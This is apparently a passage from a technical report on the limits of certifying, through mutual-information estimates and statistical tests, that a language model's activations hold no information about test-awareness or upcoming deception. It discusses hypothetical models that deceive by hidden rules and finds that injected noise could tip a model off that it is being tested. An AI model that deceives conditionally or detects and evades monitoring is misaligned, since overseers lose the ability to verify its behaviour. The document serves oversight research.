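The team observes only the reading. If it is zero, there may be no information and nothing for the probe to get wrong. There may also be 0.693 nats of information, cancelled by a divergence of 0.693 nats because training failed to find the pattern. MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE likewise have a gap between the information and the reading, which depends on how far the critic is from the best one.

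Parity is an extreme case. Suppose the signs of the 4,096 coordinates are random and independent, and the label is yes when an even number of 20 particular coordinates are negative. The activation determines the label, so I(R;C) = ln 2 = 0.693 nats. But someone who knows only 19 of the 20 signs learns nothing about the label.

A neural network trained in the usual way will almost certainly miss this. Training follows the gradient of the loss, which depends on which 20 coordinates matter only through the correlation between the label and a function of the activation, the rate at which the network's output changes with one of its weights. There are about 7 × 10^53 ways to choose 20 coordinates out of 4,096, and the parities of different choices are uncorrelated, so any one function's squared correlations with all these parities add up to at most 1. The typical correlation is therefore no more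 than about 10^−27, whereas the random error in a correlation measured on 8,000 examples is about 0.01. Making the network larger does not help. Its reading on held-out prompts stays at about zero, even if it memorises the training labels and reads nearly 0.693 nats on the training data.

The critic fails even though its training data are almost certainly sufficient. If negative signs count as 1 and positive signs as 0, each training example is a linear equation in 4,096 unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With 8,000 examples, Gaussian elimination would almost certainly identify the 20 coordinates within minutes, if every label is correct. A claim about all the information in R has to cover this example, even though it is artificial. A language model trained by gradient descent would have as much trouble learning such a code as the critic has, unless someone built it in deliberately.

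Less contrived data can produce the same result. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, generated pairs of 500-dimensional vectors that always shared 4 bits (2.8 nats), and varied the number of hidden dimensions over which those bits were spread. With 10 hidden dimensions, the InfoNCE estimate reached the full 4 bits with a few hundred samples. With 100, it fell short even with about 100,000 samples. With 500, each dimension carried about 0.008 bits, and the estimate stayed far below 4 bits at every sample size tested. Below a threshold number of samples, the estimates were close to zero however large the critic was. A theoretical argument for Gaussian data suggests that the number of samples needed is roughly the square of the number of hidden dimensions, divided by the information.

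### Why CLUB does not supply an upper bound

Absence claims need an upper bound, and some neural estimators offer one. The best known is CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, which Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2020:

I(R;C) ≤ E_P[ln p(C|R)] − E_Q[ln p(C|R)].

Here p(C|R) is the true conditional distribution (or density, for a continuous label). If the team knows it, the inequality is valid but can be loose. For the sign that matches the label 90% of the time, CLUB gives −0.325 + 1.204 = 0.879 nats, which exceeds both the true mutual information of 0.368 nats and the 0.693 nats that a yes/no label can carry at most.

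A team that knew p(C|R) would not need CLUB, because it could average the remaining uncertainty and compute I(R;C) directly. In practice, a trained network q(C|R) replaces the true distribution, and the inequality can then fail. In the parity example, a probe that has learned nothing answers 50% every time. Both averages are then ln ½, so CLUB gives exactly zero when the true value is 0.693 nats. A failed search for a good probe thus lowers the supposed upper bound along with the lower bounds. The formula remains an upper bound only if q is accurate enough, and checking this requires H(C|R), the unknown the team set out to estimate.

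### Benchmarks with known answers

Lee and Rhee test estimators on realistic data whose mutual information is known. They pick a class at random, say the digit 0 or 1, and draw two different images of it. The images share only their class, so their mutual information is exactly 1 bit. Combining several such images into one adds up the bits, and corrupting the class of one image with a set probability gives fractional values. A 10% chance of corruption leaves 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats. They also build a text version from BERT's vectors for film reviews.

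No estimator was best on images, text and simulated Gaussian data alike, and a larger critic did not always improve accuracy. Accuracy fell little as representations grew to as many as 10,000 numbers. With 16 separate sources of shared information, every estimator became inaccurate on the Gaussian data, although some remained accurate on images and text. MINE was relatively robust to irrelevant backgrounds. For a team studying activations, the most worrying result is that estimates for ResNet-50, an image classifier, were accurate for the upper layers but could be badly wrong for the lower ones. The upper layers are calculated from the lower ones, so the lower layers contain at least as much information about the class, but the estimator was less able to find it.

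To know the true mutual information in their benchmark, Lee and Rhee needed classes that a simple classifier can separate almost perfectly, so they fine-tuned BERT on the review labels. Good scores therefore show that estimators can measure information that is easy to find, but not that they can measure hidden information.

### A protocol for reliable estimates

Abdelaleem and colleagues have gone furthest in telling users when to distrust a neural estimate. Their protocol works as follows:

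1. Choose an estimator (InfoNCE by default) and a critic suited to the data.
2. Split the data into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10, and estimate the information in each part separately.
3. During each training run, follow the reading on held-out data, find the point where it peaks, and report the training reading from that point.
4. Enlarge the critic's internal representation until the estimates stop rising.
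5. Plot the estimates against γ. If they lie close to a straight line, extend it to γ = 0, which corresponds to unlimited data, and report that value with an interval. Otherwise, report that the estimation failed.

The protocol works well when the shared structure is simple. On the 500-dimensional vectors with 10 hidden dimensions, its estimate was very close to the true 4 bits with only 256 samples. On pairs of noisy digit images that shared only their digit, it estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of about 3.3. In a harder simulated case with 8 bits, SMILE alone greatly overestimated the mutual information as the sample grew, but a version with a regularised critic stayed accurate.

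Abdelaleem and colleagues designed the protocol for scientists who fear false discoveries. They stress that it never significantly overestimated the true value, and are not very concerned about modest underestimation because it vanishes with more data. But when the claim is that a concept is absent, underestimation is the dangerous error, and more data may not remove it. In the parity example, the estimate would be about zero on every part of the data and at every critic size. The points would lie on a flat line, and the protocol would report zero with a narrow interval. Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may be unreliable, even when the line is straight, if the critic is far from the best possible one. Their interval describes the scatter in the critic's estimates, so it is not an upper confidence bound on the mutual information.

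### Two estimators that disagreed on a language model

The choice of estimator can change the measured mutual information severalfold on a real language model. In *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening*, Tai (2026) estimated how much information the hidden states of code-writing models share before and after a prompt is reworded. Tai reduced the states for 164 programming problems to 8 numbers each and applied two estimators, MINE and a nearest-neighbour method that has no critic. For each example, the nearest-neighbour method finds the distance to the third-nearest neighbour using both variables together, then counts how many examples lie within that distance on each variable alone. Lower counts mean the variables share more information.

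On simulated Gaussian pairs with a true mutual information of 0.06 nats, the nearest-neighbour method estimated 0.06 and MINE estimated 0.36. MINE estimated 0.38 on shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero. When the true value was 0.14 nats, MINE's estimates were nearly the same for the original pairs (0.38) and the shuffled ones (0.36). These variables were continuous, but for comparison, a yes/no guess that carries 0.14 nats is right about 76% of the time. Above about 0.4 nats, MINE's estimates for original and shuffled pairs differed clearly, and its error stayed within 0.23 nats.

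On the hidden states themselves, MINE gave estimates between 12 and 28 nats, and the nearest-neighbour method gave estimates between 3.4 and 3.8. Neither range is credible as an absolute value. If the true value were 12 nats, Tai would have needed more than 160,000 shuffled pairs, by Song and Ermon's formula, to bring the standard deviation down to 1 nat, but had only 164 examples. In one case, MINE's estimates had a standard deviation of nearly 12 nats over three random seeds. The nearest-neighbour formula cannot return more than about 3.84 nats with 164 examples and three neighbours, and its highest estimates were 3.84, so it had probably hit its ceiling. Tai uses both methods only to rank cases and to separate true pairs from shuffled ones, which they did consistently.

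Ustaomeroglu and colleagues train an encoder instead of a critic. The encoder replaces a block of hidden states with one of at most 1,024 codes, and they calculate mutual information by counting how often codes occur together. In simulations built from a language model's hidden states, with known amounts of shared information, the estimates correctly ranked the cases from least to most. They point out that the absolute values mean little, because the number of codes caps the result and the encoding discards detail. In one experiment, the encoder reduced about 590,000 numbers to one of 256 codes. By the data processing inequality, the codes cannot share more information than the hidden states do, so even if the mutual information between codes were zero, the hidden states might still share information that the encoder discarded.

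## Which bounds the impossibility theorems forbid

A better estimator would not necessarily fix readings that are far too low, because some theorems apply to every method that computes a distribution-free bound from samples, including methods nobody has invented yet. A distribution-free bound holds with the stated confidence whatever distribution the data come from, so a team that knows little about how a model arranges its activations would want one. One theorem limits claims that the information is large, so it hardly matters for claims that a concept is absent. A different argument rules out the upper bound that an absence claim needs.

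### A ceiling on lower bounds

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that takes N samples of two variables and returns a lower bound on their mutual information. The method may work in any way at all, provided that for every distribution its number is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. They proved that for every distribution, and every N of at least 50, such a method returns at most

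2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96. This is so even if the two variables share a thousand nats.

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a lower bound on information is also a lower bound on entropy. It is therefore enough to show that N samples cannot prove that entropy is very large. The proof starts with a variable that has a vast number of possible values and constructs a second distribution that N samples cannot reliably distinguish from the first. It keeps the probabilities of the kN² most probable values, for some constant k, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the next kN² values. The new distribution has only 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²).

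Under either distribution, each of the rarer values has a probability of at most 1/(kN²), so the chance that N samples contain any of them twice is at most about 1/(2k). If none of them repeats, the samples show the same pattern of counts under both distributions, and McAllester and Stratos treat the counts as the only relevant evidence about entropy. A method valid for the look-alike must therefore return at most ln(2kN²) for the original too. With k = 34, this limit is 2 ln N + 4.2, and the chances of failure add up to less than 4%.

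McAllester and Stratos also found a mistake in the original MINE paper. Belghazi and colleagues claimed that the number of samples MINE needs grows only polynomially, but they misapplied an inequality. The corrected number grows exponentially with the range of the critic's outputs.

For 10,000 prompts the ceiling is 2 × 9.21 + 5 = 23.4 nats. A balanced yes/no label carries at most 0.693 nats, so the theorem does not rule out proving that activations carry nearly all the information about such a label. The ceiling becomes a constraint for concepts with more than about 15 billion equally likely values. The text a model is about to write could be such a concept, since three tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 have an entropy of 34.5 nats. Without assumptions, a team could not prove from 10,000 prompts that the activations carry that much information about the planned text. It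 could if it knew the entropy in advance, for instance because it had given the model a password it generated at random. It would then need to estimate only how well a probe recovers the password.

An absence claim, by contrast, needs an upper bound on the information, and therefore a lower bound on the remaining uncertainty H(C|R). Look-alikes severely limit the lower bounds on entropy that can be proved.

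### Why a distribution-free upper bound stays at its maximum

Suppose the label really has nothing to do with the activation. Each example has a new activation, which never recurs exactly, and a fair coin decides its label. The mutual information is zero. The following look-alike has almost the maximum:

1. Draw M activations from the same distribution, toss the coin once for each, and store the M activations with their labels.
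2. To produce an example, pick one stored activation at random and return it with its stored label.

Anyone who had the whole list could read the label off the activation, so I(R;C) = H(C). With M in the millions or more, the labels on the list will be so evenly split that H(C) equals ln 2 (about 0.693 nats) to several decimal places.

A team with n examples can tell the stored list from the coin only if the same stored activation comes up twice. Until then, every example from the list is a new activation with its own coin toss, just like an example from the original source. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of examples coincides with probability 1/M, so the probability of any repeat is at most n²/(2M). With n = 10,000 and M = 10^9, this bound is 5%.

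Let U be an upper confidence bound that is valid for every distribution at the 95% level. On data from the stored list, U must be at least 0.693 nats in 95% of datasets. The distribution of datasets from the coin differs by at most 5%, so U must also be at least 0.693 nats in 90% of those, although the true value is zero. M can be larger than a billion, since nobody has to build the list. With M = 10^12 the difference shrinks to 0.005%, and in the limit U must equal the maximum in 95% of datasets from the coin. Reporting 0.693 nats every time, without any data, would do as well. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because M can always be much larger than n².

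The same argument works beyond the coin example, for any distribution in which activations never recur. One can store a list of activations drawn from it with their labels, and within that list the label is a function of the activation. So a distribution-free upper bound can hardly ever fall below H(C), whatever the true mutual information is.

This derivation uses a standard tool. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) calls it the sample–resample construction and proves that the two kinds of dataset differ by at most n(n − 1)/2M. The textbook also discusses whether a test could ever let someone confidently conclude that two variables are independent. One of its exercises is to prove that a test can't support even a much weaker conclusion. If X never repeats, no valid test can reject the hypothesis that Y is an exact function of X more often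 than its permitted error rate. For probing, this means the team can't even rule out that the activation completely determines the label.

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a closely related theorem about the probability of a yes label given the features, here the activation. If a team could show that this probability is close to ½ for nearly every activation, it would have shown that the information is close to zero. But any interval for the probability that is valid for every distribution must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, with the same confidence. If the true probability is ½ everywhere, Barber's formula implies that a 95% interval has an average length of at least 0.95, however large the sample. If it is 1% everywhere, the minimum is only 0.1. So the intervals can be short when the label is nearly certain, but not when the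 probability is close to ½, which is what the team would need to show.

Labels with a continuous range, such as a graded score for deceptiveness, are worse still, because no ceiling like 0.693 nats applies. *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander, 2020) takes two unrelated variables and makes one of them, with a tiny probability ε, an almost exact copy of the other. This adds at least aε nats of mutual information, where a can be made arbitrarily large by making the copy more precise. With ε at one in a million, 10,000 samples will miss the copies 99% of the time. Copies this rare can add almost nothing for a yes/no label, because it has only two values.

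### Whether the stored list is too far-fetched

A language model does not need to contain a list of a billion arbitrary labels to produce the same kind of data. Suppose two models each deceive the user in half of their replies. In the first, the random sampling of tokens decides whether a reply is deceptive. The second applies a fixed scrambling rule to the exact wording of the prompt and deceives whenever the result is odd. If the team uses each prompt once, the two models' labels look equally random. But the last-token activation carries no information about the label in the first model and 0.693 nats in the second, where someone who knew the rule could predict every deception.

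The team may reasonably judge that ordinary training would not produce such a rule, and it can base a certificate on that judgement if the certificate lists it as an assumption. But as Pichler and colleagues point out, an assumption about the distribution is information from outside the samples. The team cannot replace it by testing more held-out prompts.

The theorem rules out no useful bound when the prompt determines the label, because an upper bound of 0.693 nats is then correct. It matters for labels such as whether the coming reply will be deceptive, where the true value might be zero and a bound near zero would have been useful.

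### Repeats, rounding and effective support size

Everything above assumed that activations never recur. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so only finitely many activations are possible. Whether this breaks the argument depends on the effective support size, which Lee and Barber (2021) define in *Distribution-free inference for regression* as the smallest number of feature values that together hold a given share of the probability, say 90%. If it is much larger than n², a sample of n points will probably contain no repeats, and distribution-free intervals for the label's probability stay wide, as in the continuous case. If it is a smaller number M, the intervals can shrink roughly in proportion to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2).

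For n = 10,000, the threshold is around 10^8. With a million equally likely activations, the sample would contain about 50 repeated pairs, and M^(1/4)/n^(1/2) would be 0.32. With 10,000 equally likely activations, the ratio would be 0.1. Most of the million activations would never appear in the sample, but the few repeats would still provide information because they show whether the same activation tends to get the same label.

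Rounding to 16 bits comes nowhere near this threshold. An activation of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible values. Many of these never occur, but the relevant quantity is how often activations repeat in practice, and Nikolaou and colleagues' search found no collisions between different prompts. Activations therefore repeat about as often as prompts do. If the team's 10,000 prompts are all different and come from a very large pool, finite precision doesn't help. The team could round the activations coarsely enough to make them repeat, but its bound would then apply only to the rounded activations, and the originals may carry more information.

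Recording activations for millions of unlabelled prompts is easy, but it wouldn't help either, because we still wouldn't know how labels depend on activations. Lee and Barber show that their lower limit on the intervals' length stays the same even if we know the distribution of the features exactly.

The team can, however, create repeats on purpose when the label belongs to the reply. It runs each prompt twice, so that the prompt's last-token activation is the same both times while the reply is drawn afresh, and counts how often the two labels disagree. If a prompt leads to a deceptive reply with probability p, the labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the uncertainty about the label is at least 4 ln 2 × p(1 − p) nats. Averaging over prompts gives

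H(C|R) ≥ 2 ln 2 × (rate of disagreement),

which is the lower bound on entropy that was missing. If half of 10,000 pairs disagree, the true rate is at least 49.2% with 95% confidence, so H(C|R) is at least 0.682 nats and I(R;C) is at most 0.693 − 0.682 = 0.011 nats. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that each labelled example is a separate draw. A stored list or a scrambling rule would give itself away at once, because its labels would never disagree.

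The method has narrow uses. For a model that deceives in 10% of its replies to every prompt, the true information is zero, but the inequality cannot give a bound below 0.076 nats. To get a tighter bound, the team would have to run each prompt more than twice. The method also works only for labels that can vary between runs of the same prompt. This excludes whether the prompt is a test and any intention that the prompt already fixes.

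### What a permutation test can establish

Evidence that a concept is present doesn't face these obstacles. Suppose a probe classifies 1,060 of 2,000 held-back prompts correctly. To check whether this could be luck, the team shuffles the labels many times, as for MINE, and scores the probe against each shuffled set. Only about 4 shuffles in 1,000 would score as high as 1,060. If activation and label were independent, the true labels would be no more likely to stand out than any shuffled set. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate of such a permutation test stays below the chosen level for every distribution and every choice of score.

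With a well-chosen score, the test also eventually finds any dependence. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that some sequence of valid tests, applied to more and more data, makes only finitely many mistakes, whatever the distribution. A long run of negative results still doesn't prove absence, because nobody knows how long the run must be. For example, a stored list of M activations starts to produce repeats after roughly √M examples, which is about 30,000 for a billion stored activations and a billion for 10^18.

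There is a neat way to see why presence and absence differ. Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, study tests that have to work with measurements of limited precision. They prove that such a test can keep the rate of wrongly rejecting a hypothesis under control only if the hypothesis is closed. This means that if a sequence of distributions all satisfy it and approach another of the distributions under consideration, that one satisfies it too. (One distribution approaches another if the average of every bounded continuous function does.)

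The hypothesis that the activation and the label are independent is closed, so a team can control how often it wrongly announces that a concept is present. The hypothesis that the activation carries at least 0.1 nats about the label is not closed, because longer and longer stored lists each carry about 0.693 nats but approach the fair coin, which carries none. To announce that the concept is absent, a team would have to reject this second hypothesis, and it could not control how often it did so wrongly.

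### "Nothing beyond topic and length"

Test prompts usually differ from ordinary prompts in ways that have little to do with testing. They may be longer, or more often about computer security. A probe that beats guessing may have detected only these differences, so a developer will often want to make the conditional claim that the activations carry no information about the label beyond what topic and length provide. With Z for topic and length, the claim is that I(R;C|Z) = 0, which means that R and C are conditionally independent given Z.

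Even detection is limited here. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) proves that if Z is continuous and a test wrongly rejects conditional independence at most 5% of the time for every distribution with a density, then the test also rejects it at most 5% of the time when it is false. However strong the remaining dependence, the test does no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. Neither a negative nor a positive result from a test with this guarantee is therefore evidence about whether dependence remains.

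We can see why by storing a list of M triples from the original distribution, each with an activation, a label and a value of Z. If no two triples have the same Z, then Z alone determines the label, so the label is trivially independent of the activation given Z. A valid test may therefore reject the list at most 5% of the time. But n draws from the list look like n draws from the original distribution, so the test can reject the original only about 5% of the time too. Shah and Peters's proof needs a more complicated argument because it covers only distributions with densities, and a list has none. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which two variables both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. To anyone who doesn't know to look at that digit, the two variables will seem strongly related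 and the third irrelevant.

The theorem does not apply to topic and length as people normally record them. With 20 topics and lengths of up to 2,000 tokens, Z has 40,000 possible values. If 10,000 prompts were spread evenly over these values, about 1,250 pairs would match in both topic and length. The team can then use a local permutation test, which shuffles labels only among prompts with the same Z. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this test is valid for every distribution. But it needs matches, and another of their exercises is to prove that no valid test can detect dependence with a probability above 5% plus the chance that some value of Z repeats. If the team instead describes the topic by an embedding of several hundred numbers, no two prompts will match, and Shah and Peters's result applies again.

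The usual remedy is to sort similar values of Z into bins and shuffle within each bin. This can fail if, for example, one bin holds all prompts of 100 to 200 tokens and the test prompts in it tend to be the longer ones, because activations that encode only length will still be related to the label within the bin. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) finds that the test is approximately valid if the distribution of the activations or of the labels barely changes within a bin.

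The limit on variation within a bin can be strict. A simple worst-case bound in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook caps the rate of extra false alarms at the largest difference within a bin times √(2n), a factor of 141 for 10,000 prompts. To keep that rate below five percentage points, the share of yes labels could vary by only about 0.05 percentage points within each bin. Chen and colleagues prove sharper bounds, including some for bins that the team forms after seeing the values of Z. They also show that a test with bins of two prompts loses little power if the distributions change smoothly with Z. Under all of these bounds, the guarantee depends on an assumption of smoothness.

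### Weaker guarantees

Shah and Peters require a single error rate that holds for all distributions at once. Most tests used in practice have a weaker guarantee. For each distribution in which conditional independence holds, their false-alarm rate eventually falls to 5%, but the sample size this takes depends on the distribution and has no upper bound. Scientists routinely use the ordinary t-test for a zero mean, which has only this pointwise guarantee if one assumes only finite variance. Whether a test of conditional independence could have the same guarantee and still eventually detect every dependence was an open question for years. Györfi and Walk claimed such a test in 2012, but Neykov and colleagues found an error in the proof.

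Sutherland settled the question in 2026, and the answer is no. For any test with a pointwise false-alarm rate of 5%, and any small number ε, there is a conditionally dependent distribution that the test will detect with a probability of no more than 5% plus ε, at least in the limit of unlimited data. The result is not as bleak as Shah and Peters's. Sutherland also constructs a test that does better than 5% against every dependent distribution, and whose chance of detection approaches

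0.05 + 0.95 × min(1, Δ/δ),

where Δ measures the strength of the conditional dependence and δ is a threshold that the user picks. Dependence above the threshold is certain to show up eventually. At half the threshold the chance is 52.5%, and at a hundredth of it 6%.

A negative result justifies concluding that the dependence is probably below the threshold δ only if the sample is large enough for the test to be close to its large-sample limit, and no single sample size is large enough for all distributions. A team with 10,000 prompts therefore cannot tell from the data whether it has enough.

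### How conditional tests fail on ordinary data

An adversary could hide information in distant decimal places, but He and colleagues doubt that this explains why conditional tests so often fail on ordinary data. They examined a popular kind of test that predicts each of the two variables from Z and looks for a relationship between the prediction errors, and they trace its false alarms to inaccurate predictions. If activations and labels both vary with length along a curve, and the fitted curves are slightly off, both sets of errors still vary with length in the same way, and the test reports a link that is due only to length. They prove that with perfect predictions, a simple test would be valid and would detect any fixed dependence given enough data. An earlier test of this type, Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure, tolerates some inaccuracy as long as the product of the two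 mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. For 10,000 prompts and variables with a variance of 1, each mean squared error would have to be well below 0.01.

When the claim is that a concept is absent, missing a dependence is worse than raising a false alarm, and these tests can miss a strong dependence. The generalised covariance measure averages over all values of Z. If Z includes prompt length, and some coordinate of the activation rises with the label in short prompts and falls with it in long ones, the average can be zero even though the activation is informative at every length. Weighting short and long prompts differently would expose the relationship. He et al. found that the choice of weights is vital to a test's power, but that weights chosen to increase power also tend to produce more false alarms.

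## Assumptions that make an upper bound possible

A distribution-free upper bound on the mutual information is useless because activations almost never recur, and the model could therefore store a list of arbitrary labels. To get a useful bound, a team must make an assumption that rules out such lists or change the model so that it cannot contain them. The most direct way is to sort activations into a limited number of cells so that they recur.

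### Sorting activations into cells

Suppose the team replaces every activation with the nearest of k reference points, so that there are only k cells. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, worked out how many samples it takes to tell a mutual information of zero from one of at least ε. For k cells and a yes/no label, the number is the smaller of

2^(1/4) k^(3/4) / ε and 2^(1/3) k^(2/3) / ε^(4/3),

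leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. Their test compares true pairs with shuffled ones, as MINE does, but it can count how often each combination of cell and label occurs, so it needs no critic. It gives the right answer at least two times in three, and the majority verdict of 25 independent runs is right more than 95% of the time. If the cells carry ε nats or more, the test will therefore rarely call them independent.

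A yes/no guess that is right 66% of the time carries 0.05 nats of information. With that as the margin, the formula gives about 190 prompts for 16 cells and 4,300 for 1,024 cells. These are order-of-magnitude estimates because the formula omits constants.

The test may return either verdict when the information is above zero but below the margin. The information is almost never exactly zero, because that would require yes prompts and no prompts to fall into the cells in exactly the same proportions. The test could therefore fail to certify a model whose cells carry 0.001 nats, even though it should be certified.

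A tolerant test has to pass such models too. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) calculates how many samples this takes when comparing two unknown distributions, here those of yes prompts and no prompts over the cells. The difference D is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all cells. For a balanced label, the information is at most 0.347 × D nats, so showing that D is below 0.144 is enough to meet the margin. Suppose the test must also pass every model with D up to 0.072, the level at which the best guess of the label from the cell is right 51.8% of the time.

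| Cells | Prompts to tell independence from 0.05 nats | Prompts if near-independence must pass |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 190 | 380 |
| 1,024 | 4,300 | 14,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 680,000 | 12 million |

The last column could be too high by a logarithmic factor, and Canonne and colleagues left open whether it is. Tolerance takes many more prompts because measuring the size of a small dependence requires learning the probabilities of most cells, which takes almost as many prompts as there are cells, whereas a test for exact independence only has to detect that prompts in the same cell agree too often. But the formula allows a little tolerance without extra prompts. With 1,024 cells, the best guess can be right about 50.6% of the time.

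Conditional claims require many more prompts. Seyfried and colleagues' formula gives about 500,000 prompts, instead of 190, for the claim that 16 cells carry no information beyond topic and length when there are 40,000 combinations of the two.

### Too many cells or too little information

Binning each of the 4,096 coordinates separately, to keep nearly all the information, would take far too many prompts. Even two bins per coordinate give 2^4,096 cells, or about 10^1,233, for which the formula requires about 10^824 prompts. *Optimal Prediction-Augmented Algorithms for Testing Independence of Distributions* (Aliakbarpour, Azizi and Stevens, 2026) shows that a good advance prediction of the distribution reduces the number of samples a similar test needs, and that the test stays valid if the prediction is bad. But even with a perfect prediction, the team would need more than 10^600 prompts.

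The team would need fewer samples if nearly all prompts fell into a few cells. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) proves that the number of samples needed to learn a distribution is proportional to the number of cells that hold almost all of its probability, even when that number isn't known beforehand. But activations may not be this concentrated, and if each prompt lands in its own cell, the team again has no repeats to learn from.

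Binning an activation into only a few cells discards information. Suppose one coordinate is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the label is yes when the coordinate is more than ½ away from zero. The coordinate determines the label, so it carries 0.693 nats of information about the label, while its sign carries none. A team that binned by sign could correctly prove that the cells are independent of the label, but the proof would not show whether the activation carries information about it.

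### A confidence interval for cells

A test only says on which side of the margin the information lies. Stefani, Huber and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information*, derived an interval that needs no assumption except that both variables have finitely many values. It first bounds the total difference e between the observed proportions and the true probabilities, and then asks how far the mutual information can move within that distance. For two cells, a yes/no label and 95% confidence,

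e = √((2/n) ln(14/0.05)),

and the interval extends (e/2) ln 3 + 3h(e/2) nats on either side of the estimate, where h(x) is the entropy of a yes/no variable with probability x.

For 10,000 prompts, e is 0.034 and the interval extends 0.27 nats each way. Even if the observed proportions showed no dependence, the team could claim only that the information is below 0.27 nats. Reducing this bound to 0.05 nats would take about 570,000 prompts. With 16 cells and 10,000 prompts, the interval extends 0.68 nats, which is almost the maximum information possible for a yes/no label.

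Much of this width comes from the derivation, which takes the worst case separately for each of the three entropies that make up the mutual information. In an example with 100,000 samples, Stefani and colleagues got an interval 0.303 bits wide, while the narrowest possible was about 0.007 bits. A refined version that uses the observed proportions was 0.105 bits wide. Narrower intervals would help a team with few cells, but they would still apply only to the cells.

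### Adding noise

The team can change the model instead of simplifying its description of the activations. For example, it can add fresh Gaussian noise B to the activation R on every run, so that later layers receive only R + B. A stored list of labels is then useless unless its entries are far enough apart to distinguish through the noise.

*PAC Privacy* (2022), a paper on limiting what the output of a computation reveals about its input, gives a bound that holds for any distribution of R. If every coordinate has the same signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), meaning its own variance divided by the variance of the noise, then

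I(S;R + B) ≤ (d/2) ln(1 + SNR),

where S is the prompt and d is the number of coordinates. Once S is known, only the noise in R + B remains uncertain, so the information equals the entropy of R + B minus the entropy of B. Among all distributions with given variances and covariances, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so treating R + B as Gaussian can only raise the result. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, point out that the bound is exact only if R + B really is Gaussian. Otherwise it overstates the information, which is the safe direction for an absence claim.

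For 4,096 coordinates and a limit of 0.05 nats, ln(1 + SNR) must be at most 0.05/2,048, so the SNR can be at most about 0.000024. The noise then needs a standard deviation about 200 times that of the signal. That much noise covers only one token position, and later layers can read the others. Covering all positions of a 1,000-token prompt would require a standard deviation about 6,400 times that of the signal.

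The team could add less noise by fitting it to the activations. In *PAC Privacy*, the amount needed depends on how many directions the activations vary in. If they varied equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, noise ten times as large as the signal in those ten would be enough. But a more serious problem is that the bound limits information about the entire prompt, and a model that receives only 0.05 nats of information about its prompt cannot answer it. Adding noise only along a probe's direction would preserve the rest of the prompt, but it would not limit how much information the other directions carry about the label.

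Models can tolerate milder noise. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) added Gaussian noise to GPT-2's prompt embeddings, at up to 0.4 times the embedding scale. On small samples from four benchmarks, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by at most 1.3% and accuracy fell by at most 0.67 percentage points. If the embedding scale is the standard deviation of a coordinate, the SNR at the highest setting is 6.25. With the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2, the bound is about 760 nats per token. A token from GPT-2's vocabulary has an entropy of at most 10.8 nats, so the bound is too high to rule anything out.

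In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) added noise throughout the layers of eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, at the tokens of one sentence, and asked easy questions such as which of two sentences was about animals. Every model answered perfectly until the noise passed some threshold, and then its accuracy fell. Below that threshold, the models could already detect the noise. When asked whether a sentence had been perturbed, none answered yes more than 12.6% of the time without any perturbation, but most answered yes at least 95.9% of the time at the strongest noise that didn't reduce their accuracy. A developer who added noise only during tests might therefore give the model a new sign that it was being tested. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep the noise in the deployed model,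 which the certificate requires anyway because it covers only the model with the noise.

The bound on information about the prompt also applies to a label such as "this is a test", which the noise does not affect. It does not apply to whether the coming reply will be deceptive, because the noise can influence that and R + B may reveal the noise. In the extreme case, where R is constant and the model deceives exactly when the first coordinate of R + B is positive, the activation fully determines whether the model deceives but contains no information about the prompt.

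### When a narrow bottleneck is realistic

Another way to limit information is to let only a short message through. A message with m possible values carries at most ln m nats about anything. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) describes a working system of this general kind, in which a user's device sends compressed embeddings to a model on a server. The system reduces the 3,584 numbers for each token of Qwen2.5-7B to 112 and rounds them with some randomness. At the same level of privacy, the model predicted text better than with plain Gaussian noise. But even at one bit each, 112 numbers can carry up to 78 nats, so the limit on message size can't rule out that they reveal a yes/no label, which needs only 0.693 nats.

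Counting alone therefore cannot exclude a yes/no concept unless the message carries less than one bit. It could exclude concepts with very high entropy, such as a long password. For a yes/no label, a bottleneck is useful when combined with the finite-alphabet test. If an early stage of a system passes the later stage only one of 16 codes, then the cells contain everything the later stage has, rather than a coarse summary of it, and a few hundred prompts may be enough to test them.

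This seems realistic for a component with a small job, such as choosing which of several programs should handle a request, but it is not realistic for a general-purpose language model, which needs far more than a few codes to follow a conversation. Using 1,024 codes at each of 100 token positions would allow about 10^301 possible messages.

### Smoothness

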